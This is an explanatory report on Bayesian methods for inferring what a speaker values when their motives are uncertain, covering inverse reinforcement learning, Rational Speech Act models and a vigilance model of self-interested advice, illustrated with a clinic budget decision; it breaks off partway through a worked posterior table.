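# Inferring someone's values from what they say when their motives are uncertain

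## Statements about values and the motives behind them

Inferring values from statements means working out what someone cares about from what they say, without knowing why they say it. The methods come from statistics, the psychology of communication and a branch of machine learning that estimates preferences from behaviour.

Suppose a clinic manager has one budget to give out and announces that it will go to whichever project lead cares most about their project. One lead then says that their project, a new appointment system, matters greatly to them. This may be true, but a lead who cared little about appointments and badly wanted the two extra staff that come with the money would have good reason to say the same thing.

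### Reward functions and Bayes' rule

A reward function assigns each outcome or action a number for how good it is for a given person. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) uses the economists' term, "utility function", for an equation that takes in a person's situation and returns a number for how much they value it. One candidate reward function for the colleague gives 10 to a working appointment system and 1 to two extra staff. Another gives 1 to the system and 10 to the staff. The colleague would want the budget under either one, so wanting it doesn't tell the manager which is right. The manager can't observe the numbers and has to assign a probability to each candidate.

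Bayes' rule gives the way to revise that belief when evidence arrives. Write $r$ for a candidate reward function and $u$ for the statement:

$$P(r \mid u) = \frac{P(u \mid r)\,P(r)}{P(u)}$$

$P(r)$ is the prior, the probability of a candidate reward function before the colleague spoke. $P(u \mid r)$ is the likelihood, the probability that someone with that reward function would make the statement. $P(r \mid u)$ is the posterior, the probability of the candidate after the manager has heard the statement. $P(u)$ is the probability of hearing the statement, averaged over every candidate, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1.

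Suppose the manager initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the colleague cares a lot about the appointment system. Over lunch, when no budget is being discussed, a colleague who cares a lot would say so with probability 0.9, and one who doesn't would say the same with probability 0.1. Hearing it raises the manager's estimate to (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), or 79%. Once money depends on the answer, colleagues who don't care will say it far more often, perhaps with probability 0.6, and hearing it raises the estimate only to 39%. If they said it as often as colleagues who do care, the estimate would stay at 30%.

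People seem to treat a choice as weaker evidence of a preference when almost anyone would make it. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, showed participants 47 choices between bundles of items and asked how strongly each choice suggested that the chooser liked one item, X. Participants gave the highest ranking to a choice of X alone over four other single items, and a much lower one to a choice of X bundled with three other items over a single item. When the items are sweets, almost anyone would take four over one, so that choice carries little information about whether the chooser likes X. Similarly, a statement that anyone would make carries little information about the speaker's values.

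The evidence suggests that an indifferent colleague would not always claim to care. In Fischbacher and Heusi (2008), subjects reported a draw that determined their own pay. Of these subjects, 39% were fully honest, and many of the others lied but did not claim the draw that paid most. *The effect of honesty and superior authority on budget proposals* (Rankin, Schwartz and Young, 2008) describes earlier research with similar findings for subordinates who request budgets and could gain by misreporting. People may behave differently in a clinic than in a laboratory game, and the 0.6 above remains a guess. Still, a speaker's stake in a statement is a poor reason, by itself, to treat the statement as worthless.

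Evidence can also inform the prior. Stanley and colleagues had people choose between allocations of payoffs to themselves and a stranger. Most gave the stranger's payoff positive weight, but gave their own about nine times as much. A manager who knows nothing particular about a colleague could use these weights as a prior.

### Three things the listener may want to learn

The target reward is the reward function that the listener wants to learn, and it need not be the speaker's. So far the manager has asked what the colleague values. The manager might instead ask whether funding the appointment system would be good for the manager, who has waiting-time targets to meet, or for the patients. The colleague's statement "This matters greatly to me" is evidence on all three questions, but its strength varies greatly between them.

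On the colleague's own values the sentence is direct testimony, and few people are better placed to give it. The main worry is motive.

The colleague's sentence doesn't mention the manager's interests. It is evidence about them only if the colleague's enthusiasm tends to go along with what helps the manager, for example because the colleague knows about the targets and wants to help meet them. Advice is a clearer example of a statement used to infer what is good for the listener. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) asks participants to imagine that a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner recommends a credit card and collects a referral bonus of between $0 and $1,000. The listener wants to know whether the card suits them. A $1,000 bonus is enough to explain the recommendation, so the recommendation lends less support to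 the card being any good. Statisticians call this explaining away, and a formal speaker model makes it precise by giving the speaker and listener separate reward functions.

How much the manager can learn from the colleague about what is good for patients depends on whether the colleague knows what patients need and whether the colleague's feelings follow it, since people often care greatly about bad projects. The same applies to moral claims. If the colleague says that it would be wrong to close the evening clinic, the manager wants a ranking of outcomes that holds no matter who is speaking, and the colleague's sincerity helps only a little in finding it.

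New facts affect the answers to these questions by different amounts. Suppose the manager discovers that the colleague's promotion depends on the money. The sentence is now weaker evidence of devotion to the appointment system, although the manager has learned that the colleague probably values the promotion. The manager's belief about the patients barely changes, since the sentence carried little information about them to begin with. Suppose instead the manager learns that the colleague ran the appointments desk for ten years. That makes the colleague much more credible about patients, but it gives less support to the claim to care more than the other project leads.

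### Why a statement can depart from the truth

A speaker can mislead a listener out of ignorance, self-interest, or a wish to be kind or look good, or by misstating what they mean.

People can also be ignorant of their own values. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) compares the features that participants said were important to their decisions with the features that best accounted for their choices. Participants who relied on very few features still reported relatively more of them as relevant. They may not have known how simple their rule was, or they may have wanted to seem thorough, and the comparison doesn't show which. Economists have long distinguished stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which show in their choices. According to *Alignment Revisited* (2025), stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable answers. A gap between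 stated and revealed preferences is therefore not enough to establish why they differ.

People can misstate their values even when they are well informed and have no ulterior motive. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of someone who tells a robot not to go into the water. A robot that stands still all day has complied, but a person who wanted that would have asked for it. The phrase "matters greatly" is similarly imprecise, since one colleague uses it for anything above average and another uses it for only two things in a career.

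Self-interest is the obvious possible motive in the budget case. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) point out in *Epistemic Vigilance* that a speaker who wants to produce some effect in an audience does best to choose the information most likely to produce it, true or false. Whether this leads to deception depends a great deal on what the listener does with the answer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proves that, in its model, a speaker has no incentive to deceive an assistant that aims to maximise the speaker's payoff. The clinic manager can't do that for every lead, because they share one budget and what one gains another loses. The manager also created much of the incentive to exaggerate by announcing that the money goes to whoever cares most.

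The wish to be kind or to look good can distort a statement even when no money is involved. In *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020) model a conversation in which Bob recites a poem and asks Ann how good it was. Ann may want to inform Bob, make him feel good and present herself well, all at once. If she says "amazing", Bob has to work out both how good the poem is and whether Ann was just being nice. "Terrible" is easier to interpret, because kindness can't explain it. The colleague at the clinic might likewise overstate their devotion out of loyalty to the teammate who designed the system, or because indifference to patients looks bad.

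These causes need different remedies. If the manager asks again on several days, slips of wording will tend to cancel out, but the budget will bias the answer in the same direction every time, and so will a mistaken picture of oneself.

Sperber and colleagues use the term "epistemic vigilance" for the mental mechanisms people use to guard against being misinformed by others. On their account, a reliable informant must be competent (have genuine information) and benevolent (intend to share it). Ignorance is a failure of competence, and clumsy expression is best grouped with it, since the speaker means well but conveys the wrong thing. Self-interest threatens benevolence. Wu, Liu and Oktar (2025) use the term "motivational vigilance" for attention to benevolence, which involves tracking the intentions and incentives behind what people say.

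White lies don't fit the scheme well. Ann is benevolent towards Bob in the everyday sense, but she doesn't intend to tell him what she thinks of his poem. Formal models use "benevolence" to mean the weight a speaker puts on the listener's reward, and a speaker can give that reward a lot of weight without being honest.

A person can know a subject well and still have a motive to mislead others about it. Sperber and colleagues imagine Joan, who can generally be trusted about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Her knowledge of prints is the same on both occasions. A listener who judged her equally reliable on both would either ignore her expertise or overpay for a print. Sperber and colleagues argue that motive is the larger problem because other people are mistaken no more often than we are, while their interests rarely coincide exactly with ours.

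Watching a speaker's face does little to help people judge the speaker's motives. Research reviewed by Sperber and colleagues found that people are bad at detecting lies from non-verbal signs, even after training and even when the liars are three years old. The alternative is to reason from what the speaker could know and stands to gain. People often do this, but it takes effort, and they also rely on general impressions. In an experiment by Willis and Todorov, which Sperber and colleagues cite, trustworthiness ratings made after seeing a face for a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit.

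### From acts to statements

Machine learning has a well-developed method for inferring values from what people do, called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced the inverse method in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The method predicts how someone pursuing a candidate reward function would act in the circumstances and compares the prediction with what the person did, and candidates that make the observed behaviour probable gain support.

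Rawat and Rust (2026) write in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning they know of is in Google Maps. Its developers fitted a model of travellers' route preferences, with 360 million parameters, to 110 million trips, and its recommendations improved overall route quality by 16 to 24%. Rawat and Rust also stress that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well, a problem that more computing power cannot solve.

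A common likelihood for acts, which Jeon and colleagues use, is

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

where $c$ is the act that the person chose and $c'$ runs over all the acts that were open to them. The rationality parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At 0 they choose at random, and as it grows they almost always take the act with the highest reward.

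This formula needs a number $r(c)$ for each option. A route has features from which to calculate it, such as length and number of hills, but a sentence doesn't. To assign a reward to the sentence "Do not go over the water", Jeon and colleagues first map it to the robot behaviours consistent with it, then take the reward of those behaviours. They treat a written reward function similarly, following inverse reward design, where the written function is evidence of what the designer had in mind.

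Mapping sentences to behaviour is enough when the speaker wants the listener to do well by the target reward. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) explicitly assume this in *How to talk so AI will learn*. Their speaker resembles a guide on a mushroom-foraging trip, who knows which mushrooms are good and chooses words to maximise the listener's reward. The guide can give an instruction ("pick that one") or describe what a feature is worth ("blue ones are bad"), and the listener infers the reward function from the guide's choice of words. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that a listener who is wrong about how the speaker chooses words can draw wrong conclusions from them.

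The probability that the colleague at the clinic says "this matters greatly to me" depends on what the manager will do on hearing it, how much the colleague would like that result, and how much the colleague minds misleading people. The likelihood therefore has to include the motive $m$ as well as the reward function $r$, and becomes $P(u \mid r, m)$. This is less of a problem for acts, because they often require giving something up. A colleague who stays until nine to fix the appointment system has given up the evening, whatever the manager concludes. But the difference is one of degree, because staying until nine in the week before the budget meeting is partly a statement to the manager.

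### The order of work

For the manager, the whole procedure runs as follows.

1. List the candidate values and motives in pairs, and give each pair a prior. The colleague may care about appointments and be speaking plainly, or care about appointments and be pressing for money, or want only the staff. Pairs matter because the two can go together: a colleague who cares most about the project also has the most to gain from exaggerating.
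2. Write down a speaker model, which gives the probability of each thing that the colleague could have said under each pair. The alternatives include "it matters somewhat" and saying nothing.
3. Compute the posterior over pairs, $P(r, m \mid u) \propto P(u \mid r, m)\,P(r, m)$, where $\propto$ means "is proportional to". Adding up the pairs that share a reward function gives the probability of that reward function, whatever the motive.
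4. Check the result. The manager can replace the 0.6 with 0.4 or 0.8 and see whether the decision changes, and can ask whether any number of similar statements would ever separate the pairs that remain.
5. Where they would not, look for better evidence, meaning something that the remaining candidates would say or do differently. The manager could offer to fund the appointment system without the two extra staff, and see whether the colleague still wants it.

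## Modelling how motives shape what a speaker says

The second step of that procedure requires a speaker model. *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* (Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, 2024) presents one for advice from people who may gain by giving it. The model infers what is good for the listener, but most of its parts also apply to a speaker who is describing their own values.

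Suppose the clinic manager has to buy one of three booking systems, and a colleague who has used all three says the first is good. The colleague may be getting a referral fee from the company that makes it.

### Cooperative speakers and deceptive ones

Oktar and colleagues started from the Rational Speech Acts framework, in which a listener interprets a statement by working out why the speaker chose it over the alternatives. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, explain it with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker has one word to point out one of these objects, and says "blue", which fits both the blue square and the blue circle. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else, and in the model would do so two times out of three. A speaker who meant the blue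 square would say "blue" half the time, because "blue" and "square" each fit two objects. The listener therefore compares one half with one third, and gives the blue square a 60% chance.

This only works if the speaker wants to be understood. In the standard version, the speaker aims only to give the listener an accurate belief and to save effort. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021) replaces the accurate belief with a good outcome, so the speaker picks words that will lead the listener to act well. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) describes a listener who infers the speaker's reward function from what they say, which is close to the manager's problem in the budget case. But both papers assume a cooperative speaker, which a colleague who is after a fee may not be.

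Two models of deception assume that the speaker gives no weight to the other party's interests. In *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents* (Oey, Schachner and Vul, 2022), a sender sees the true state of the world and reports whichever state it expects to benefit it most, given the chance that the receiver will call the report a lie. In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), a buyer hides which fruit they prefer so that a seller won't raise its price.

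The manager doesn't know which kind of speaker the colleague is. Oktar et al. therefore represent the speaker's cooperativeness as a number that the listener can be uncertain about.

### The vigilance model

The model has four parts, each of which feeds into the next.

**The literal listener.** Write $w$ for a possible state of the world, which here is a full list of what each booking system is worth to the manager. The literal listener, $L_0$, takes a statement $u$ at face value:

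$$P_{L_0}(w \mid u) \propto T(u,w)\,P(w)$$

$T(u,w)$ is 1 if statement $u$ is true in state $w$ and 0 if it is false, and $P(w)$ is the prior. The literal listener assigns zero probability to every state in which the statement is false and keeps the relative odds of the rest.

**The listener's choice.** Having updated, the literal listener works out how good each action $a$ can be expected to be, by averaging its reward $R(a,w)$ over the states that are left:

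$$\bar{R}_L(a,u) = \sum_w R(a,w)\,P_{L_0}(w \mid u)$$

It then chooses between the available actions with some noise:

$$\pi_{L_0}(a \mid u) = \frac{\exp(\beta_L\,\bar{R}_L(a,u))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta_L\,\bar{R}_L(a',u))}$$

Here $\pi_{L_0}(a \mid u)$ is the probability that the literal listener takes action $a$ after hearing $u$, and $a'$ ranges over all actions. This is the noisy choice rule from inverse reinforcement learning, with $\beta_L$ as the listener's rationality parameter.

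**The speaker.** The speaker cares about what the listener will do, and has a reward function $R_S(a)$ for it. The listener's true reward is $R_L(a)$. The speaker mixes the two into a joint reward:

$$R_{\text{Joint}}(a) = \lambda R_L(a) + (1-\lambda) R_S(a)$$

Benevolence, $\lambda$, runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the colleague thinks only of the referral fee, and at 1 only of what suits the manager. The speaker predicts what the listener would do after each possible statement, and tends to choose the statement that leads to the highest joint reward:

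$$P_S(u \mid R_S, R_L, \lambda) \propto \exp\Big\{\beta_S \sum_a R_{\text{Joint}}(a)\,\pi_{L_0}(a \mid u)\Big\}$$

The sum is the joint reward that the speaker can expect from saying $u$, and $\beta_S$ is the speaker's rationality parameter.

**The vigilant listener.** The manager, as a vigilant listener, uses the speaker's formula as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. The manager may not know the colleague's stake or benevolence, so the formula averages over them:

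$$P(R_L \mid u) \propto P(R_L) \sum_{R_S,\,\lambda} P_S(u \mid R_S, R_L, \lambda)\,P(R_S)\,P(\lambda)$$

If the manager does know one of them, its prior puts all the weight on one value.

The speaker's formula doesn't reward telling the truth, so the modelled speaker says whatever will best steer the listener, whether or not it is true. The speaker also expects the listener to take statements at face value. This is a strong assumption about people who have met scepticism before, for example from a manager, and a more sophisticated speaker would allow for the listener's doubts.

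### The published simulation

Oktar and colleagues simulated a minimal case in which the listener has three actions, $a_0$, $a_1$ and $a_2$. Each is worth 0 or 1 to the listener and, independently, 0 or 1 to the speaker, with all combinations equally likely beforehand. The speaker can make one of six statements: "$a_0$ is worth 0", "$a_0$ is worth 1", and the same for the other two actions. Both rationality parameters are 10. The speaker says "$a_0$ is worth 1".

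A literal listener now values $a_0$ at 1 and the other two actions at 0.5, since it has heard nothing about them. With $\beta_L = 10$, it picks $a_0$ 98.7% of the time. If it had heard "$a_0$ is worth 0", it would have picked one of the other two, so a speaker in this simulation has a great deal of influence over its choice.

When the vigilant listener believes that $\lambda = 0$, it ignores the statement. A purely selfish speaker would say the same thing whatever $a_0$ was worth to the listener, so the listener's estimate of the chance that $a_0$ is worth 1 stays at 50%. The listener believes the speaker more as $\lambda$ rises, and less as the speaker's own reward from $a_0$ grows. The effect of this reward is much smaller for a benevolent speaker and disappears at $\lambda = 1$.

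Oktar and colleagues plot these results as curves. Using their settings in the equations gives the following probabilities that $a_0$ is worth 1 to the listener.

| Speaker's benevolence | Speaker gains nothing from any action | Speaker gains 1 from $a_0$ only |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0$ | 50% | 50% |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 90% | 69% |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 92% | 92% |

The fall from 90% to 69% is an example of explaining away. It happens even though the two parties' rewards are independent, so a gain for the speaker doesn't indicate a loss for the listener.

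Even a perfectly benevolent speaker gets the listener only to 92%. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from cases where all three actions are worthless to the listener. A benevolent speaker then doesn't care which action the listener takes, so the modelled speaker picks a statement at random. A real adviser would probably say that all three were bad, but the simulation doesn't include that statement.

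The top left cell is also odd. In this model, a speaker with no stake and no benevolence is useless because they have no reason to say one thing over another. They become credible only if they care at least a little about the listener. Yet we tend to trust witnesses who have nothing to gain, and people with no stake who don't much care about us often tell us the truth anyway. This suggests that the model leaves out a preference for honesty.

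### Turning the model towards the speaker

The manager in the budget case wants to know what the colleague values, which is $R_S$ rather than $R_L$. The published model already contains the answer. Before any averaging, the posterior covers all three unknowns:

$$P(R_L, R_S, \lambda \mid u) \propto P_S(u \mid R_S, R_L, \lambda)\,P(R_L)\,P(R_S)\,P(\lambda)$$

Oktar and colleagues sum out $R_S$ and $\lambda$ to get the listener's reward. Summing out $R_L$ instead gives

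$$P(R_S, \lambda \mid u) \propto P(R_S)\,P(\lambda) \sum_{R_L} P_S(u \mid R_S, R_L, \lambda)\,P(R_L)$$

which is a posterior over the speaker's own reward function and benevolence together.

This changes which speakers are informative. In the simulation, a statement from a speaker with $\lambda = 0$ taught the listener nothing about the listener's own reward, but it raised the probability that $a_0$ is worth 1 *to the speaker* from 50% to 92%. Similarly, a purely selfish colleague who recommends the first booking system tells the manager very little about the system but quite a lot about what the colleague wants. With $\lambda = 1$, the listener learns about their own reward and nothing about the speaker's.

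So the manager needs to know which kind of speaker the colleague is, and can't tell from the statement alone. A kind colleague describing an action that is good for the manager would say the same things as a selfish colleague describing an action that is good for themselves. In the simulation, the two parties' rewards have the same prior, and the speaker's formula stays the same if we swap $R_S$ with $R_L$ and $\lambda$ with $1-\lambda$. A listener who starts out thinking high and low benevolence equally likely will therefore still think so after hearing "$a_0$ is worth 1", and after any number of further statements about the same three actions.

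Outside knowledge about either party's reward breaks the tie. If the manager buys the system and it turns out to be useless, it becomes less likely that the colleague was benevolent. Scontras and colleagues describe the same pattern in a model of politeness, where a listener who knows either the true state or the speaker's goals can infer the other.

### A speaker who describes their own values

In the simulation, the speaker talks about what the options are worth to the listener. But the colleague who says "this project matters greatly to me" is talking about themselves, and gains if the manager believes it. The following adaptation is this report's own, not Oktar et al.'s, and nobody has tested it.

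Let $r$ be the colleague's reward function. The literal listener is now a manager who believes what the colleague says about $r$, and hands out the budget accordingly. The speaker model becomes

$$P_S(u \mid r, m) \propto \exp\big\{\beta_S\,[\lambda B(u,r) + (1-\lambda) G(u,r) - h\,(1 - T(u,r))]\big\}$$

$B(u,r)$ is the manager's expected gain from believing statement $u$ when the colleague's reward function is $r$. The manager wants the money to go to someone who cares, so the manager loses by believing a false claim. $G(u,r)$ is the colleague's expected gain from being believed. It includes the money, the staff, and the manager's good opinion, which may be worth having no matter who gets the budget. $T(u,r)$ is 1 if the statement is true of $r$ and 0 if it is false, so $h$ is a penalty the colleague feels for saying something false. The motive $m$ consists of $\lambda$ and $h$.

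The main addition is the honesty penalty $h$. It seems necessary because many of Fischbacher and Heusi's subjects were honest even when lying would have paid. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) provides a precedent, modelling persuasive speakers who balance the belief they want to produce against staying consistent with the truth.

To see how the parts interact, suppose that the colleague is either devoted to the project or indifferent to it, and can say that it matters "greatly" or "somewhat". "Greatly" is true of a devoted colleague and "somewhat" of an indifferent one. Let $s$ be what the colleague gains if the manager believes "greatly" rather than "somewhat", and assume that it is the same in both cases. Let $b$ be what the manager gains from believing "greatly" when it is true, and loses from believing it when it is false. The log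 odds that the colleague says "greatly" are then

$$\text{devoted: } \beta_S\,[(1-\lambda)s + \lambda b + h] \qquad \text{indifferent: } \beta_S\,[(1-\lambda)s - \lambda b - h]$$

The stake $s$ pushes both kinds of colleague towards the claim equally, so only benevolence and honesty can make them behave differently. If $\lambda$ and $h$ are both 0, the two expressions are identical, and what the colleague says should not change the manager's beliefs.

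If the colleague has some benevolence or honesty, the strength of the evidence depends heavily on the size of the stake. With a large stake, both kinds of colleague say "greatly" nearly every time, so hearing it is weak evidence. But a colleague who has a lot to gain and only says "somewhat" has given strong evidence of indifference. When $s$ is negative, saying "greatly" goes against the colleague's interest and becomes strong evidence of devotion. In the limit of a very negative $s$, it multiplies the odds of devotion by $\exp\{2\beta_S(\lambda b + h)\}$, the most that any single statement can do in this setup.

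Barnett and colleagues found a similar effect for arguments. When a prosecutor who wants a conviction calls a single witness with circumstantial evidence, jurors may become less inclined to convict, since a prosecutor with better evidence would have used it. In their experiment, the effect appeared only among participants who expected the speaker to lead with their strongest evidence. Similarly, when someone asking for money says of their project that "it matters somewhat", the manager should lower their estimate, even though the statement is positive.

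Equal stakes are a simplification. A devoted colleague probably wants the budget more, because they want the project as well as the staff. Then even a selfish and dishonest colleague's claim is slightly informative, until the stakes get so high that everyone makes it.

The adaptation also assumes that colleagues know their own values, just as Oktar and colleagues assume that the speaker knows what the options are worth to the listener. Scontras and colleagues describe the standard way to relax this assumption, which is to have the speaker choose words by averaging over their own uncertain beliefs. A colleague who is wrong about their own values will then mislead the manager however honest they are, even when $h$ is high.

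### When both parties gain together

The simulation made the two parties' rewards independent, but often they aren't. Suppose the colleague who recommends the first booking system will have to use it at the front desk every day. The colleague then has a large stake in the choice, possibly larger than a referral fee, but most managers would take this as a reason to trust the recommendation, because a system that crashes is bad for both the colleague and the manager.

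*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* adds a parameter for this, $\rho$, which runs from −1 to 1. If an action is worth $x$ to the speaker, where $x$ is between 0 and 1, the probability that it is worth 1 to the listener is

$$P(R_L = 1 \mid R_S = x) = \begin{cases} (1-\rho)\cdot 0.5 + \rho\, x & \text{if } \rho \ge 0 \\ (1-|\rho|)\cdot 0.5 + |\rho|\,(1-x) & \text{if } \rho < 0 \end{cases}$$

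At $\rho = 0$, an action has a 50% chance of being worth 1 to the listener, whatever it is worth to the speaker. The two rewards always match at $\rho = 1$ and are always opposed at $\rho = -1$. At $\rho = 0.6$, an action has an 80% chance of being worth 1 to the listener if it is worth 1 to the speaker, and a 20% chance if it is worth 0 to the speaker.

When $\rho$ is positive, a high stake supports trust in two ways. First, if the manager knows that the colleague would benefit from the first system and that the two tend to benefit from the same things, the system is probably good, even before the colleague says anything about it. Second, selfishness becomes less harmful. When $R_S$ and $R_L$ are equal, the joint reward $\lambda R_L + (1-\lambda)R_S$ is the same for every $\lambda$, so a selfish colleague gives the same advice as a kind one.

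Because of the first effect, listeners trust the speaker less than they appear to. At $\rho = 1$, for example, a manager who knows exactly what the colleague stands to gain doesn't need to hear the recommendation.

The experiment that used this parameter presented participants with a credit card referral bonus split equally between the two parties, estate agents who earned the highest commission on steeply discounted houses, and doctors whose payments from a drug company depended on their past success in treating patients. Participants became more trusting as these incentives grew. The experimenters had also asked each participant how closely the two parties' interests were tied, and fitted a value of $\rho$ for each answer. A manager has to estimate $\rho$ from knowledge of how the payoffs work.

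Negative values of $\rho$ are useful too. Oktar and colleagues describe $\lambda$ as running between full cooperation and pure deception, but when the speaker's and listener's rewards are independent, a speaker at $\lambda = 0$ is indifferent to the listener. Their recommendation is uninformative, so the listener has no reason to do the opposite. A selfish speaker's recommendation counts against an option only when $\rho$ is below 0. Participants in the 2024 study rated a card below neutral when a stranger recommended it for a bonus, so some of them may have assumed that the stranger's interests conflicted with their own.

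If the winning lead in the budget case had to run the project personally for two years, an indifferent colleague would gain much less from being believed, and a devoted one might gain more. This difference would make the claim informative.

### Kindness and self-presentation

In the vigilance model, the more a speaker cares about the listener, the more the listener should believe them. The polite-speech model of Yoon and colleagues has it the other way round. Their simpler speaker chooses words $u$ about a true state $s$, such as the quality of Bob's poem, to maximise

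$$\phi\,\ln P_{L_0}(s \mid u) + (1-\phi)\,E_{P_{L_0}(s \mid u)}[V(s)] - C(u)$$

The first term rewards informing the listener. The second is the value $V(s)$ of the state to the listener, averaged over what they believe after hearing the words, so it rewards good news whether or not the news is true. $C(u)$ is the effort of saying $u$. The weight $\phi$ sets the balance between informing and pleasing, and the listener infers $\phi$ together with the state. At $\phi = 0$ the speaker cares only about making Bob feel good, so he learns nothing about his poem from "amazing".

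The two models give different results because they define the listener's reward differently. The manager benefits from buying the right system, so a false belief about it does harm. Bob benefits from believing that his poem is good, at least until he sends it to a publisher. Any numerical measure of a speaker's benevolence therefore has to be based on which of these benefits the speaker is trying to provide. A friend can score high on both, and their praise of our poems will then be much less informative than their advice on booking systems.

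Yoon and colleagues' full model adds a third aim, being seen as someone with certain goals. They gave 202 participants scenarios in which Ann is asked about Bob's work, and told them whether she wanted to be informative, kind or both. When the work was bad and Ann wanted to be both, participants tended to have her say things like "it wasn't terrible". The model with all three aims explained the choices at least 50,000 times better than any model with fewer. Although nobody had told participants that Ann cared how she looked, self-presentation carried the largest weight in the fitted model in every condition: 0.62 when the goal was to be informative, 0.44 when it was to be kind and 0.54 when it was to be both.

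In this model, a speaker who wants to *appear* honest will be more negative than one who is simply honest. In the budget case, this undermines the rule that harsh statements are more credible than flattering ones. A colleague who criticises their own project may be candid, or may have noticed that the manager likes candour.

Speakers also adjust to what they think the listener believes. *The alignment model of indirect communication* (Achimova, Franke and Butz, 2025) models people who express opinions but want to avoid open disagreement. If Alex calls an election result amazing and Bo replies that it is "interesting", Bo probably dislikes it. If Alex had called it awful, the same reply would suggest that Bo is pleased. A manager who opens the meeting by praising the appointment system will find it harder to learn what anyone thinks of it.

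### Choosing the priors

The equations require numbers for benevolence, stakes and rationality, and researchers mostly get the first two by asking participants. Participants in the advice studies rated each speaker from 0 ("entirely self-interested") to 100 (cares only about you), and rated how good it would be for the speaker to get the bonus. In the 2025 study, researchers rounded these ratings and used them as $\lambda$ and $R_S$. They also raised $\lambda$ to a power fitted to the data, because people don't use the trust scale evenly. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked language models the same questions, using separate conversations for trust, incentives and the quality of the offer.

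This is a sensible way to test whether a listener reasons consistently, because it compares their conclusions with their own opinions of the speaker, but it doesn't show whether those opinions are right. For that, a manager needs outside evidence about how benevolent people tend to be. Stanley and colleagues found that people weighted their own payoffs nine times as heavily as a stranger's, which corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 0.1. People who have worked together for years presumably give each other's payoffs more weight.

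Spreading the prior on $\lambda$ over a range is safer than picking one value, because a manager who is certain that $\lambda = 0$ can never learn otherwise, however well the colleague's advice turns out. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* reports simulations in which overcautious agents lost out because they mistook innocent partners for tricksters. However, Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, found that listeners who allowed for bias learned more slowly than trusting ones but recovered the truth more accurately, even from speakers who only wanted to persuade. So some suspicion is worthwhile when the listener has time to hear more.

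A model should measure stakes by what the outcome is worth to the speaker, which isn't proportional to money. In the 2024 study, each tenfold increase in the referral bonus raised its rated value by roughly the same amount. In the clinic, two extra staff are worth more to a lead whose team is overworked.

The rationality parameter is the hardest to set. Scontras and colleagues say that it generally has no direct theoretical interpretation, and that most models in this family use values between 0 and 20. Yoon and colleagues gave every value in that range equal prior probability and estimated the parameter from their data. The 2025 advice study fitted separate values for the speaker and the literal listener. A manager with one sentence from one colleague has too little data to fit the parameter, and has to average over a plausible range.

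A sensible range for $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards, because a value of 10 with rewards between 0 and 1 is the same as a value of 1 with rewards between 0 and 10. It also depends on $\lambda$ when the speaker has no stake, because the published formula then contains $\beta_S$ and $\lambda$ only as a product. A careless speaker who cares a lot about the listener then behaves exactly like a careful one who cares less, and the listener can tell them apart only when the speaker has a stake.

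Averaging over unknown settings weakens the conclusions but protects against confident mistakes. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022) gives an example with a cooperative speaker whose horizon (how far into the future they want their words to apply) the listener has to guess. A listener who assumed too long a horizon overgeneralised and did worse than one who took the words literally. Treating the horizon as unknown led to more cautious inferences and avoided the problem.

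The list of things the speaker could have said deserves as much care as these numbers. Scontras and colleagues call the choice of alternatives an open issue, and suggest including silence where a speaker might reasonably prefer to say nothing. In the clinic, silence was hardly an option if the manager went round the table and asked every lead how much their project mattered. If the colleague came to the manager's office unprompted to say how much their project mattered, silence was an option, and the manager should compare the colleague who came with all those who stayed away.

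## Computing the posterior over values and motives

Once the manager has priors and a speaker model, computing the posterior takes only arithmetic. The example below has only two values and two motives, and its numbers are illustrative.

The colleague's true value for the new appointment system is either high or low, with probability 0.5 each. The colleague is candid with probability 0.7 and self-interested with probability 0.3. A candid colleague reports the truth 90% of the time. A self-interested colleague wants the money and says "high" 95% of the time, whatever the truth. In the adapted speaker model, the self-interested colleague would have a large stake and no benevolence or honesty penalty.

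### One statement

Suppose motive and value are independent before the colleague speaks, so the prior for each pair is the product of the two separate priors. The colleague then says "high".

| Value and motive | Prior | Chance of saying "high" | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, candid | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.3150 | 49.6% |
| Low, candid | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.0350 | 5.5% |
| High, self-interested | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.1425 | 22.4% |
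| Low, self-interested | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.1425 | 22.4% |

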